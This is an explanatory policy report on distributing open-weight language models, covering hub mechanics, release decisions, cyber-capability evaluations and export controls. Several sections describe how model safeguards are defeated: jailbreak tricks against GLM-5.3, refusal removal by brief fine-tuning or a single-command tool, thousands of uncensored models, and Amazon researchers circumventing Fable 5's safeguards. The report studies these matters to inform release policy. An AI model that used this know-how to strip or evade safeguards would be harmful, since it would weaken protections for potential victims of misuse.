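# Sharing large language model weights across organisations and borders: distribution, verification and control

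## What is transferred when a model is shared

A large language model is a computer system that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. It consists of an architecture, which is a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions, and weights, which are the numbers used in those multiplications. Current models have billions of weights, sometimes trillions. Training, which is long and expensive, adjusts the weights until the predictions are good. The trained weights are stored on disk as ordinary files, and the developer shares the model by copying those files.

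Some developers put the files on a public website, while others send them to a single customer, a research partner or their own office in another country. A model is open-weight if the public can download its weights, whatever the licence allows. An open-source release must include more than the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition and found that none came with the recipe for the training data. The recipient can run or alter the model, but usually does not get what is needed to reproduce the weights.

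### Holding the weights or using a service

Most people who use a language model never have a copy of its weights. They send text to machines run by the developer or a licensed company and receive only the model's answer. The operator can log or filter the exchange, replace the model, or close the user's account.

Someone who holds the weights can run the model on their own or rented machines without the developer's involvement. They can work offline, train the model further on private data, or train it to stop refusing requests. They also have to pay for the hardware, and they get fixes only by obtaining a newer version.

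Hugging Face, which runs the main model hub (a public site for downloading models), encountered this difference while investigating a break-in by an AI agent. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a digest of the company's summer report, staff first submitted the captured attack code to leading closed models, but the models' safety guardrails blocked the work. They finished the analysis with an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on their own infrastructure. An attacker with the same files could have used the model just as freely.

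Governments have their own reasons to prefer holding a copy. Hugging Face (2026) argued in its spring report that open weights let public institutions adapt a model to local data under national law and run it on domestic hardware, with less reliance on foreign-controlled clouds. The company has an interest in this argument because its business is built around open models, but the technical claims are correct.

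### How large the files are

Multiply the number of weights by the bits that each one takes up, then divide by eight to get bytes. For a model with 70 billion parameters (another word for weights):

- at 16 bits each, 70 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 140 billion bytes, or 140 GB;
- at 4 bits each, 70 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 35 billion bytes, or 35 GB.

Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 values and four bits only 16, so the smaller file stores every weight less precisely. This rounding is called quantization. Real files are somewhat larger than the figure above. In one common 4-bit scheme, each block of 32 weights shares a 16-bit scaling factor, which adds half a bit per weight and brings the total to about 39 GB. Running the model takes additional memory for the conversation.

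A 39 GB file fits on a cheap memory stick, but the largest open models are too big for one. According to The AI Wire, the biggest Chinese release of each month in the first seven months of 2026 had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters. The largest of these would take up about 5.6 TB at 16 bits per parameter, or 1.4 TB at 4 bits, and would need at most a few ordinary hard drives.

### Inside a model repository

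Each model on a hub has a repository, which is a folder with a recorded history. Every fixed version, or revision, has its own identifier. Hubs took this arrangement from software development, where a tool called Git keeps all past versions of all files. Git works poorly with files of many gigabytes, because copying a repository means fetching its entire history. Hugging Face's documentation page *Xet* explains that the hub therefore keeps small "pointer files" in Git and puts the weights in separate storage. Someone who copies only the Git part gets a folder that looks complete but doesn't contain the weights.

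A program that loads the model first reads the configuration, a short text file that lists the architecture's name and dimensions, such as the number of layers. The program uses this to build an empty structure, then fills it with numbers from the weight files. Large models usually come as dozens of weight files plus an index that maps each block of numbers to its file, and loading fails if any weight file is missing.

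Before a model can process text, the tokenizer splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each with a number from a fixed list. With the wrong tokenizer, even an intact set of weights produces nonsense. The model also takes in a conversation as one continuous sequence of tokens, so the chat template specifies where the operator's instructions go, which marker opens the user's turn and where the answer should start. Anyone who edits the template can add an instruction to every conversation without changing the weights.

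Some repositories also contain program code, because standard software can build a model from its configuration alone only if it already supports the architecture. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a new method for encoding word positions, which every user would have to reimplement if the designers didn't ship their code. However, loading a model that comes with code can run a stranger's code on the recipient's machine.

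The model card and the licence are written for people to read. The card describes how the developer trained the model, what it is for and where it fails, though some uploaders leave it as an unfilled template. The card also has a few machine-readable fields. *Model Atlas*, a dataset of repository records that accompanies *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas* (2025), has columns for the licence, the architecture, the base model and the relation to that base model. The licence column has 104 different values. The licence sets out what the recipient may do. The licensor can enforce it through contracts and courts, but the files run just as well for someone who ignores it.

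Weight files come in several formats, and three of them matter most for safety and for reach:

- Pickle is the Python language's general method of saving objects, and a pickle file is in effect a list of steps for rebuilding them, which can include running arbitrary code. Siddiq and colleagues cite earlier findings of malicious pickle models on public hubs that opened remote control of the victim's machine or stole passwords.
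- A safetensors file has a header that lists the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, and after that only the numbers. Reading it runs no code from the file.
- GGUF is the format of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, and it packs the weights, usually quantized, together with the tokenizer, the settings and often the chat template. Repositories that declare it grew by 464% in seven months of 2026, The AI Wire reports, against 16% for those that declare transformers, the standard Python library.

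### Who handles the files

A model's developer trains it, and its uploader, often someone else, puts the files on a hub. In late October 2026, Hugging Face's *Models* listing page showed 117,000 downloads for the Chinese company DeepSeek's own repository of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and 1.38 million for a compressed GGUF version from another account, ISTA-DASLab. Some of that twelvefold gap may come from how downloads are counted. A download is a retrieval of files, as Friedman points out in *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, and the counting rules differ from library to library. Third-party uploads are common for other models too. Of 28,531 GGUF conversions of Alibaba's Qwen models, Qwen itself published 54, according to The AI Wire.

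ISTA-DASLab's version is a derivative, a model made from another by further training, merging or compression. Makers of derivatives range from university laboratories to hobbyists, and Hugging Face says they shape much of what typical users can run. These makers also change how models behave. Of the thirty models on the first page of that October listing, four were advertised in their names as having refusals removed, and two of these were versions of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

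The files pass from the uploader to the user through companies that store and deliver them. The hub keeps the repository. A mirror is a second site that serves copies of the hub's files, for instance where the hub is slow or blocked. A cloud provider rents out the machines on which a customer stores and runs the model. Many organisations keep approved copies in a registry, a server that stores versioned packages and delivers them to machines on request. The end user may not know which model they are using or whose copy it is.

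According to Siddiq and colleagues, users trust the hub's reputation and default settings, the hub trusts contributors to publish safely, and contributors rely on the hub to isolate and verify what they upload. Each party can therefore believe that another is doing the checking.

### Two meanings of "region"

In cloud computing, a region is a group of data centres in one area, which a customer chooses for speed, price or legal reasons. Lawyers use the word to mean a jurisdiction, a territory with its own rules on exports, privacy or AI. Copying weights between two cloud regions inside the United States crosses no border, but an engineer in Singapore who opens a file from a Frankfurt data centre has moved it between jurisdictions, perhaps without noticing. Repositories on Hugging Face carry a tag such as "region:us" that gives the place of storage, so a model trained in China can carry that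 tag.

A company that downloads an American model may well be running Chinese weights. Most of the American open models above 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tuned, compressed, converted or hardware-adapted versions of Chinese ones, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026), a Chinese news account of Hugging Face's summer report. Lambert and Brand (2026), who followed about 1,500 leading open models, found that Chinese models overtook American ones in adoption in the summer of 2025 and then widened the lead.

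### The size of the hubs

Siddiq and colleagues counted about 2.1 million models on Hugging Face in January 2026. By October, the site's own listing showed 3,192,960, about 50% more. The site also holds a million datasets and 1.5 million small applications, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), which cites the company's autumn report. Hugging Face's ownership may be changing. In August 2026, 钛媒体's *英伟达129亿美元买下Hugging Face，开源社区终究逃不过委身巨头的宿命？* reported that the chipmaker NVIDIA was buying the company for $12.9 billion.

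Alibaba and a committee of the China Computer Federation started ModelScope, the largest Chinese hub, in November 2022. *Global Value and Practical Exploration of the AI Open Source Ecosystem* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), ModelScope's own publication, reports that it has over 170,000 models and more than 25 million users. Hugging Face reported over ten times as many models but only 13 million users for 2025, so the two sites may define users differently.

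Downloads are concentrated in very few repositories. Hugging Face reported in March 2026 that the 200 most downloaded models, 0.01% of the total, accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. The AI Wire reports that in Hugging Face's summer figures, 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of downloads. Friedman found the same pattern among the 3,000 most popular models on one day in July, with the top ten accounting for 24.8% of that group's downloads and the top hundred for 53.4%.

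The trend is not in doubt, but the exact numbers are somewhat questionable. In spring the company reported that about half of the models on its hub had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and in summer it reported that 85.6% did. Lifetime totals cannot fall, and the hub did not add nearly enough new repositories in between to explain the increase, so the two reports must have counted differently. The summer report also lists 1.55 billion downloads of a single small model in seven months, whereas *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study by Longpre and colleagues, covers 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models over five years.

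That small model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, turns sentences into lists of numbers for search engines, and automated systems download it repeatedly. Models under one billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads and those above 100 billion for 1%, again by the summer figures. The concentration of downloads across the hub therefore mostly reflects small utility models. A hub that carefully checked its few hundred most-downloaded repositories would cover most of its traffic, but it could still miss most copies of a large language model, because these are spread across converted versions from many accounts.

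### Uncontrolled transfer

An uncontrolled transfer happens when a copy of the weights reaches someone whom the responsible party did not approve, cannot trace or cannot compel to delete it. The responsible party may be the developer or a company that accepted the developer's terms. Any one of the three failures is enough, so the definition is broad and includes lawful copying.

Models are most commonly shared through a public release that people then copy onward. DeepSeek put V4.1-Flash on a public hub, others converted it, and still others downloaded the conversions. All of this was allowed, but DeepSeek has no list of who holds the files and cannot recall them. Derivatives are also hard to count. The Next Web's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* contrasts Alibaba's claim of more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives with the 151,448 that Hugging Face found on its own site. In the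 dataset *hf derivatives monthly*, 94,320 of 134,553 Qwen derivatives are adapters, which are small add-on files that need the original weights to work, rather than copies of the weights.

A leak occurs when a copy of a model's weights spreads against the developer's wishes. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for access, and about a week later the weights were circulating on a public file-sharing network. Meta could not trace the people who downloaded them there or make them delete their copies.

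The third case is harder to notice. Suppose a company's research office accepts the terms for a gated repository, a hub page whose files can be downloaded only after the user requests access or accepts terms. The office puts the files in the company registry, and a foreign subsidiary that the terms exclude copies them from there. The developer's records show only one approved download. The company can still repair the damage, since its registry may have logged the subsidiary's request and it can order the subsidiary to delete the copy. It can no longer do so if someone at the subsidiary passes the files on. The LLaMA leak probably began similarly, with a permitted copy held by an approved applicant.

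## Deciding whether to release the weights

A developer that keeps its weights private can still publish them later, but it can never make them private again after that, because strangers hold copies. A mistaken release therefore differs from most later mistakes in a transfer, such as a damaged file or a badly worded licence, which people can fix.

### What the developer can still do under each option

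There are roughly four ways to let other people use a model, and each leaves the developer with less control than the one before.

- With online access only, the developer runs the model and can monitor, update or stop it at any time.
- With named partners, the developer admits a short list of organisations. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete software exploits on its own. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that the partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. If partners only use a hosted model, the developer keeps every control. If they receive the files, it has to rely on contracts and audits.
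- With a gated download, the developer knows who asked for the files and can turn people away. Afterwards it can write to the recipients but cannot see what they do, and gated files sometimes leak.
- With an open download, the developer sees little more than a download count. It can publish a corrected version, but there is no guarantee that other developers will adopt it, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Closing the download page still slows the spread, according to UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a 2025 guide from the British government's AI Security Institute.

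Supporters of open weights accept that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. Microsoft, NVIDIA, Google, OpenAI and many other technology companies conceded both points in July 2026, when they signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter in favour of open models. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, said the same a few days later.

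A developer can also widen access in stages. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai spent that time evaluating the model's safety with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and then published all 320 billion parameters under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register for access to their models that are best at exploiting flaws, and have set no end date for this requirement.

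A developer that waits loses a few weeks of adoption but can respond to the test results. That only works if a bad result could stop the release. If the end date is fixed, the delay mostly gives defenders time to prepare before the release, and two weeks is not long for organisations that take months to update their software.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Most government tests of open models in 2026 concerned hacking. In July, UK AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Institute staff gave each model 70 short security tasks, from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. They also let the models attack "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. For each open model, the staff looked for a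 closed model with a similar score and counted the months between the two release dates.

The American counterpart is CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, ran them on its own servers and combined the results of many benchmarks into one score. It had evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring (CAISI, 2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a similar combined score from the research group Epoch AI.

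| Open model | What was measured | Evaluator | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | overall ability | CAISI | about 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 short hacking tasks | UK AISI | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | overall ability | CAISI | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | hacking, combined score | CAISI | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 70 short hacking tasks | UK AISI | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | simulated network attacks | UK AISI | just under 7 |
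| GLM-5.3 | hacking, combined score | Barry | 6–7 |

The same model can be five or eight months behind, depending on the test. UK AISI's main finding was that the gap in hacking had narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months. But the newer figure is based on two models, and GLM-5.3, which came out later, is 6–7 months behind on Epoch's score. These are too few data points to show a trend in either direction. If Barry measured the gap back from GLM-5.3's release in August, it reaches January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Fasano and colleagues, who work for a competitor of Z.ai, describe GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview as similarly capable, which may overstate GLM-5.3's ability.

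Even so, GLM-5.3 can do damage. Open-source projects often publish the fix for a security flaw before users receive the update, and an attacker who reads the fix can work out the flaw. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes in Firefox into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Japan's AI Safety Institute also tested the model and found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

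Open models are also cheap to run. In 2025 NIST, which houses CAISI, announced that DeepSeek's models cost more than American ones and performed worse. But in UK AISI's 2026 figures, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and the closed Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, on tasks that both models always solved and at the developers' advertised prices.

### How well refusals hold

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. GLM-5.2 refused most of the thirty openly malicious hacking questions that CAISI sent it, even when the testers added a publicly known trick for getting around refusals. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building an exploit step by step, with no malicious purpose stated. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models in the comparison.

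Fasano and colleagues report that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, and never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that contrast, but it is plausible that Claude is harder to get past, because the developer of a hosted model can keep improving the filters around it.

All of these tests left the trained refusals in place, so they give only a lower bound on what a determined user can get. Refusals are learned behaviour stored in the weights, and further training can remove them. According to UK AISI's guide, this takes a few dozen training examples and a few minutes.

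Many people have removed the refusals from open-weight models and shared the results. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the security company 10a Labs, searched Hugging Face for models whose makers had done this deliberately. GPT-5 sorted 17,727 candidate repositories and rejected 30% as false hits. The rest included 3,471 original models, uploaded between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies of such models. No human checked the sorting, so the exact figures may be wrong. An earlier search, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), found about 11,000 uncensored models among 17,104 candidates, which is the same order of magnitude.

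The number of copies per original averages 2.4 but varies a lot. A single producer's 192 models account for about 1,800 of the copies, or more than nine each. Without that producer, the average falls to about 1.9. Copying is also more concentrated than production, with three accounts making 52% of the copies. One of these accounts, which made 936 copies, has since disappeared from the hub. 10a Labs says that copies of that account's models remain elsewhere, but doesn't count them.

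In November 2025, a tool reduced the work of removing a model's refusals to a single command. Before then, makers published about 89 original models without refusals a month, and afterwards they published about 338. The work no longer requires special skill, so a developer deciding whether to release weights should assume that a version without refusals will appear soon after the release.

There is much less evidence of actual crime. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended uncensored models, and its classifier labelled 411 of them explicitly malicious. Together the applications had about 11,600 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark, or roughly seven each, so most probably have few users. Nine were dedicated malware generators, but the list also includes ordinary chatbots, document tools and erotic role-play. A commercial service, Venice.ai, commissioned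 one of the popular uncensored models. These counts cover available software, not victims or completed attacks. But a criminal who runs a model on their own computer leaves no logs with the developer, so the lack of documented cases is weak evidence that little crime is happening.

### Marginal risk: a worked comparison

It is not enough to show that someone could misuse a model, since people can also misuse search engines and the models that are already public. A release decision should turn on marginal risk, the harm that the release adds to what would happen anyway:

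marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

The difficulty lies in the second term, because it depends on what an attacker could use instead.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI, for example, put its model Kimi K3 online on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Anyone reviewing the release that week could have made the following comparison.

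Before Kimi K3, the best open model for hacking was GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download. On a benchmark of 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser's engine for running web code, GLM-5.2 scored 24% and Kimi K3 scored 32%. In the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of 32 on average and Kimi K3 reached step 17. Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, which only closed models had done in earlier tests. Kimi K3 would therefore make an attacker limited to open models moderately more capable, and occasionally able to complete a full break-in.

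Kimi K3 adds no skill for an attacker who already has access to the best closed models. Those models reached step 28.5 on average, and for 20 of the 41 flaws they achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets the attacker run any code on the target. Kimi K3 achieved it for none. But the institutes tested these American models with their outer safeguards switched off, which an ordinary customer can't do. The comparison therefore fits a spy agency that has stolen a model better than a criminal who pays for access. The criminal's alternative to Kimi K3 is a stronger model that blocks some requests and whose operator can close the account. Kimi K3 attempted all of the attacks despite its own safeguards.

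The added risk therefore falls mainly on small organisations with weak defences. Even that may be an overestimate, because the simulated network had no defenders watching it and no penalty for setting off alarms, whereas a bank's security team would probably notice an attack.

If another company is about to publish an equally capable model, a release brings the harm forward by some months instead of creating it. That lowers the marginal risk, but every developer can make the same argument about every other, and then nobody holds back. The baseline for comparison also rises with each release. In July a reviewer would have compared Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2, and in August GLM-5.3 with Kimi K3. Each step looks modest, but GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at writing attack code as GLM-5.2, released about two months earlier. A review should therefore also compare the model with what was available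 at some fixed earlier date, such as a year ago.

### Safeguards built into the weights

A developer could try to make a model that stays safe after other people retrain it. The most effective approach so far is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. UK AISI, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford tested this by filtering a model's training data and then training the model further to try to teach it the harmful knowledge. According to UK AISI's guide, filtering was more than ten times as effective at resisting this retraining as defences added after training, with no significant loss of general performance.

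Filtering the training data gave a good result, but the method has limits. Filters applied to billions of web pages miss some dangerous text and remove some useful text. The developer has to filter before training, so filtering can't fix a finished model that does badly in its release tests. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that a user pastes into the conversation. Filtering seems better suited to biology than to hacking, because the facts needed to make a pathogen are fairly specialised, while writing an exploit draws on the general programming skill that customers want.

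Other researchers have tried tamper-resistant training, which is meant to make a finished model hard to retrain for harm. According to UK AISI's guide, a few minutes of retraining on a few dozen examples defeats current methods, just as it defeats ordinary refusals. Some developers ship a separate filter program with the weights. Anyone can switch it off, but it still helps users who want to avoid accidents. Developers cannot currently rely on built-in safeguards alone for a model that would be dangerous without them.

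### The case for open release

Open weights have large benefits, which critics acknowledge. Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. A hospital or law firm can run one on its own machines without sending confidential records to a supplier. No company can change or retire the model after the user has built a product on it. UK AISI's Model Transparency team does safety research that requires access to the weights. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that speakers of minority languages can train an open model further on text in their own language.

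Reducing dependence on a supplier matters most outside rich countries. Lehdonvirta and colleagues, cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), found that only 39 countries host public cloud data centres and only 30 of those offer the chips AI needs. A government elsewhere can either send its data abroad or run a small open model at home.

Some of these benefits do not require a fully open download. Many researchers could work under a partner agreement, and a hospital could keep its data just as private with a gated copy. But users are independent of the developer only if the developer cannot take the model back. In that case the developer also cannot undo a dangerous release, so no licence can give users this independence without the risk.

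People disagree most about whether open weights help defenders. The signatories of the open letter argue that defenders need models as strong as the attackers' and that many outside testers find more flaws than one company can. The Hugging Face investigation, in which closed models blocked the analysis, supports them. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) also lists authorised security testing among the legitimate uses. Amodei doubts that openness generally favours defenders. He argues that in biology, an attacker with a good enough model might quickly make a dangerous virus from widely available materials, while a vaccine programme takes years.

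Neither side has shown that its answer holds across fields. Lee's Firefox result suggests that attackers have the advantage for a time in software too, since they need only a working exploit while millions of users wait for an update. Anthropic's partner programme shows that defenders can find thousands of flaws without open weights, but the developer chooses the partners and may never choose a small company or a foreign hospital.

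Most of the participants also have money at stake. Axios notes in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) that NVIDIA sells chips to anyone who runs a model. Anthropic competes with free models. OpenAI signed the letter in July, and in August its president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open models with hacking skills close to those of the best models.

### Does restriction push risk out of sight?

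Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open models can backfire. If people lose access and get nothing in return, some will use AI informally and without supervision. Institutions will depend more on foreign clouds, and demand will move to suppliers outside Western regulation. The total risk may stay the same while regulators see less of it.

The evidence for this is indirect. Gomes cites an American case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted NVIDIA chips, and a Gartner survey in which 69% of 302 security managers knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools. Both show that people get around bans, but neither shows what users do when a developer decides not to publish a model. The first concerns chips rather than weights, and the second concerns public AI services, whose operators can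 keep logs.

The reasoning also has a gap. Gomes describes activity moving from places that auditors can partly see to places they can't, but someone who runs downloaded weights on a private computer is already out of sight. If that person switched to an online service because no good open model existed, supervision would increase.

Gomes compares weights to encryption software, which the United States failed to contain in the 1990s because anyone could copy the code. The comparison is a good reason to doubt that bans on already public models would work. It is a much weaker argument for releasing a new model, because nobody can copy unreleased weights without stealing them.

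Gomes also points out that closed models share the weakness of open ones. Qi and colleagues removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's retraining service, with ten examples and for less than $0.20. Companies that sell retraining do face this risk, but OpenAI can inspect the examples, close the account and delete the altered model, while the publisher of an open model can do none of these.

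The paper's claim is narrower than its title suggests. Gomes accepts that limits on access can reduce real risks, especially for extreme capabilities, but objects to restricting access without offering a supervised alternative. Gomes would prefer that alternative to be a new generation of chips that can prove what they are running. Older chips without this feature would stay in use for years, and governments could abuse the feature for surveillance, as Gomes acknowledges. The new chips don't help a developer who is deciding this year. Gomes also discusses cheap, monitored cloud access, which a developer can offer now. It would keep more of the activity where someone can audit it.

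Other writers address the same problem without responding to Gomes. Amodei agrees that forbidding American companies to use Chinese open models would do nothing to stop criminals, and wants compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, also prefers compulsory testing to a ban. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most capable open models are Chinese and wants the United States to build safer ones. Hedlin's proposal answers the worry about displacement most directly, because people who want an open model would have a safer one to choose, but it would not stop anyone looking for a dangerous one. Compulsory testing needs international agreement to work, as Amodei admits, since a developer in a country without the rule could still release an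 untested model.

### What a release review should ask

UK AISI has published an example checklist for open releases. The evidence above suggests these questions, which reviewers should answer in writing before anyone sets a release date:

1. What can the model do once its refusals are gone? Outside testers with full access to the weights should retrain a copy for harmful use and measure that copy. Tests of the polite version give only a lower bound.
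2. What does it add to what people already have? Run the same tests on the best open model available, on closed models with their safeguards on, and on the best open model of a year earlier.
3. Who could run it, and at what price? Measure the cost of each completed harmful task, and test the compressed versions too, since most people will use those.
4. How long do the built-in protections last? Testers should report the hours and money it took to undo them, and what the model could do afterwards.
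5. Who needs the weights themselves? Look for named users whom online or partner access would not serve, such as hospitals that can't send records out or countries without suitable data centres.
6. Have defenders had enough time? For a model that is good at hacking, partners should report how many serious flaws they found with it and how many of the repairs have reached users.
7. Which result would stop the release? The developer should write down the thresholds before testing starts, and name a person who has the authority to say no.

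## Clearing a transfer under export and market rules

Before an organisation sends model weights abroad, even to its own office, it has to find out whether the law allows the transfer. Export controls apply to the sender, while market rules apply to whoever supplies a product to users in a territory, even from outside it. Cremean (2026) defines American export controls as federal regulations that restrict the movement of goods, services, technology, information and money across borders. For weights, the United States and China rely mainly on export controls and the European Union mainly on market rules.

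Press reports often run laws, drafts and threats together, but their legal force differs a great deal:

| Measure | Legal force |
|---|---|
| US exemption for published technology | in force |
| US licence rule for closed weights (ECCN 4E091) | withdrawn in May 2025 |
| US directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | ended on 30 June 2026 |
| US sanctions on Moonshot AI, maker of Kimi K3 | threatened in July 2026 |
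| House joint report on Chinese models | recommendations only |
| Chinese duty to register exports | in force since 16 October 2026 |
| Chinese catalogue of restricted AI technology | a draft; public comment ran until 15 November 2026 |
| EU duties on model providers | in force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |

### United States: published and unpublished weights

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations. These exempt most published technology, meaning technology that the public can get and is free to pass on. The exemption also covers the act of publishing. In an official example in *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, a researcher needs no licence to send a paper to a publisher abroad, because the transaction itself will make the results public. A developer that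 uploads weights to an open page on a hub is in much the same position, wherever the downloaders live.

Two common arrangements are less clear. Weights in a gated repository probably don't count as published if the developer turns applicants away or forbids them to pass the files on. Developers also often send weights to hosting companies a few days before a release so that the hosts can prepare. Under the official answers, a researcher may send an unpublished paper to a foreign journal for review, but it isn't clear that this extends to weights sent under a confidentiality agreement.

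For an unpublished model, the exporter has to work through four checks:

1. Look for the item on the Commerce Control List, where every entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). BIS currently applies no entry to model weights as such, so they normally fall into a residual class, EAR99, which can go to most countries without a licence.
2. Check the destination and the recipient. Embargoes on countries such as Iran and North Korea cover EAR99 items too. So does the Entity List, a register of organisations to which American exports generally need a licence.
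3. Ask what the recipient will do with the model. Military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, need a licence.
4. Find out whether BIS has written to the developer. It can tell a single company, in confidence, that a particular export now needs a licence.

Storing weights abroad is not an export if they are end-to-end encrypted, no third party holds the keys, and the server is outside Russia and the countries under a US arms embargo. This exception suits backups, but it doesn't help a company that wants to run the model abroad, because its staff there have to decrypt the files first.

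The residual class applies only because an earlier rule was withdrawn. In January 2025 the Biden administration created entry 4E091 for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. It did not cover published weights, however large the model. Exporters would have needed a licence for most countries, with exceptions for close allies. The rule took effect on 13 January with a grace period of 120 days, according to Caixin Global's *Detailed Explanation of New U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025). BIS announced the withdrawal on 13 May 2025, as the grace period was ending, so exporters never had to apply for these licences. The announcement left the formal deletion to a later notice, and 4E091 may still appear in copies of the control list.

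### The directive of 12 June 2026

Thirteen months later, the Commerce Department controlled two closed models without any entry on the list. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a letter requiring it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*), so it switched both models off for everyone.

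The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic disputed the severity, saying that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, that it found only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same. Anthropic also said that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

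The Commerce Department ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation. Anthropic had first agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Foreign users regained access to Fable 5 from 1 July, but Mythos 5, the stronger model, returned only for American organisations. Although the licence requirement had ended, the government still had a say in which foreigners could use Mythos 5, because Anthropic undertook to coordinate with it before widening access to its other partners.

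### Is online access an export?

No weights crossed a border in any of this. Tech Policy Press points out that export controls are designed for items that move from one jurisdiction to another, whereas the leading American models usually stay on servers in the United States and only access to them crosses the border. In its letter, the Commerce Department nevertheless treated the matter as an export in two ways, as sending the model abroad and as releasing it to foreigners in the United States. Lawyers call the second a deemed export because giving controlled technology to a foreign engineer in California, for example, counts as shipping it to the engineer's home country.

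Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that using a hosted model is probably neither an export nor a deemed export. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item, or merely having potential access to it, is not necessarily a release. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. A Fable user sends text and gets text back without seeing the weights, architecture or source code.

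The government's best reply is that a rival could use distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers. If enough answers allow the rival to copy the model's abilities, access starts to look like a slow transfer of the technology. The essay compares this to reconstructing a program's source code from the version that machines run. A skilled engineer can partly do this, but the rules on deemed exports still exclude the machine version. The analogy works as a reading of the current regulation but is less convincing as policy, since distillation may be considerably easier than reconstructing source code, and BIS could rewrite its definition.

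The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another route, in which a single answer from a model could be controlled technology if it contained information needed to build a controlled item. That would fit a model explaining how to make a weapons part, but it fits the June letter badly because the letter named the models and no particular answers. The letter also cited a section on military intelligence in a few countries, yet it covered foreigners from every country.

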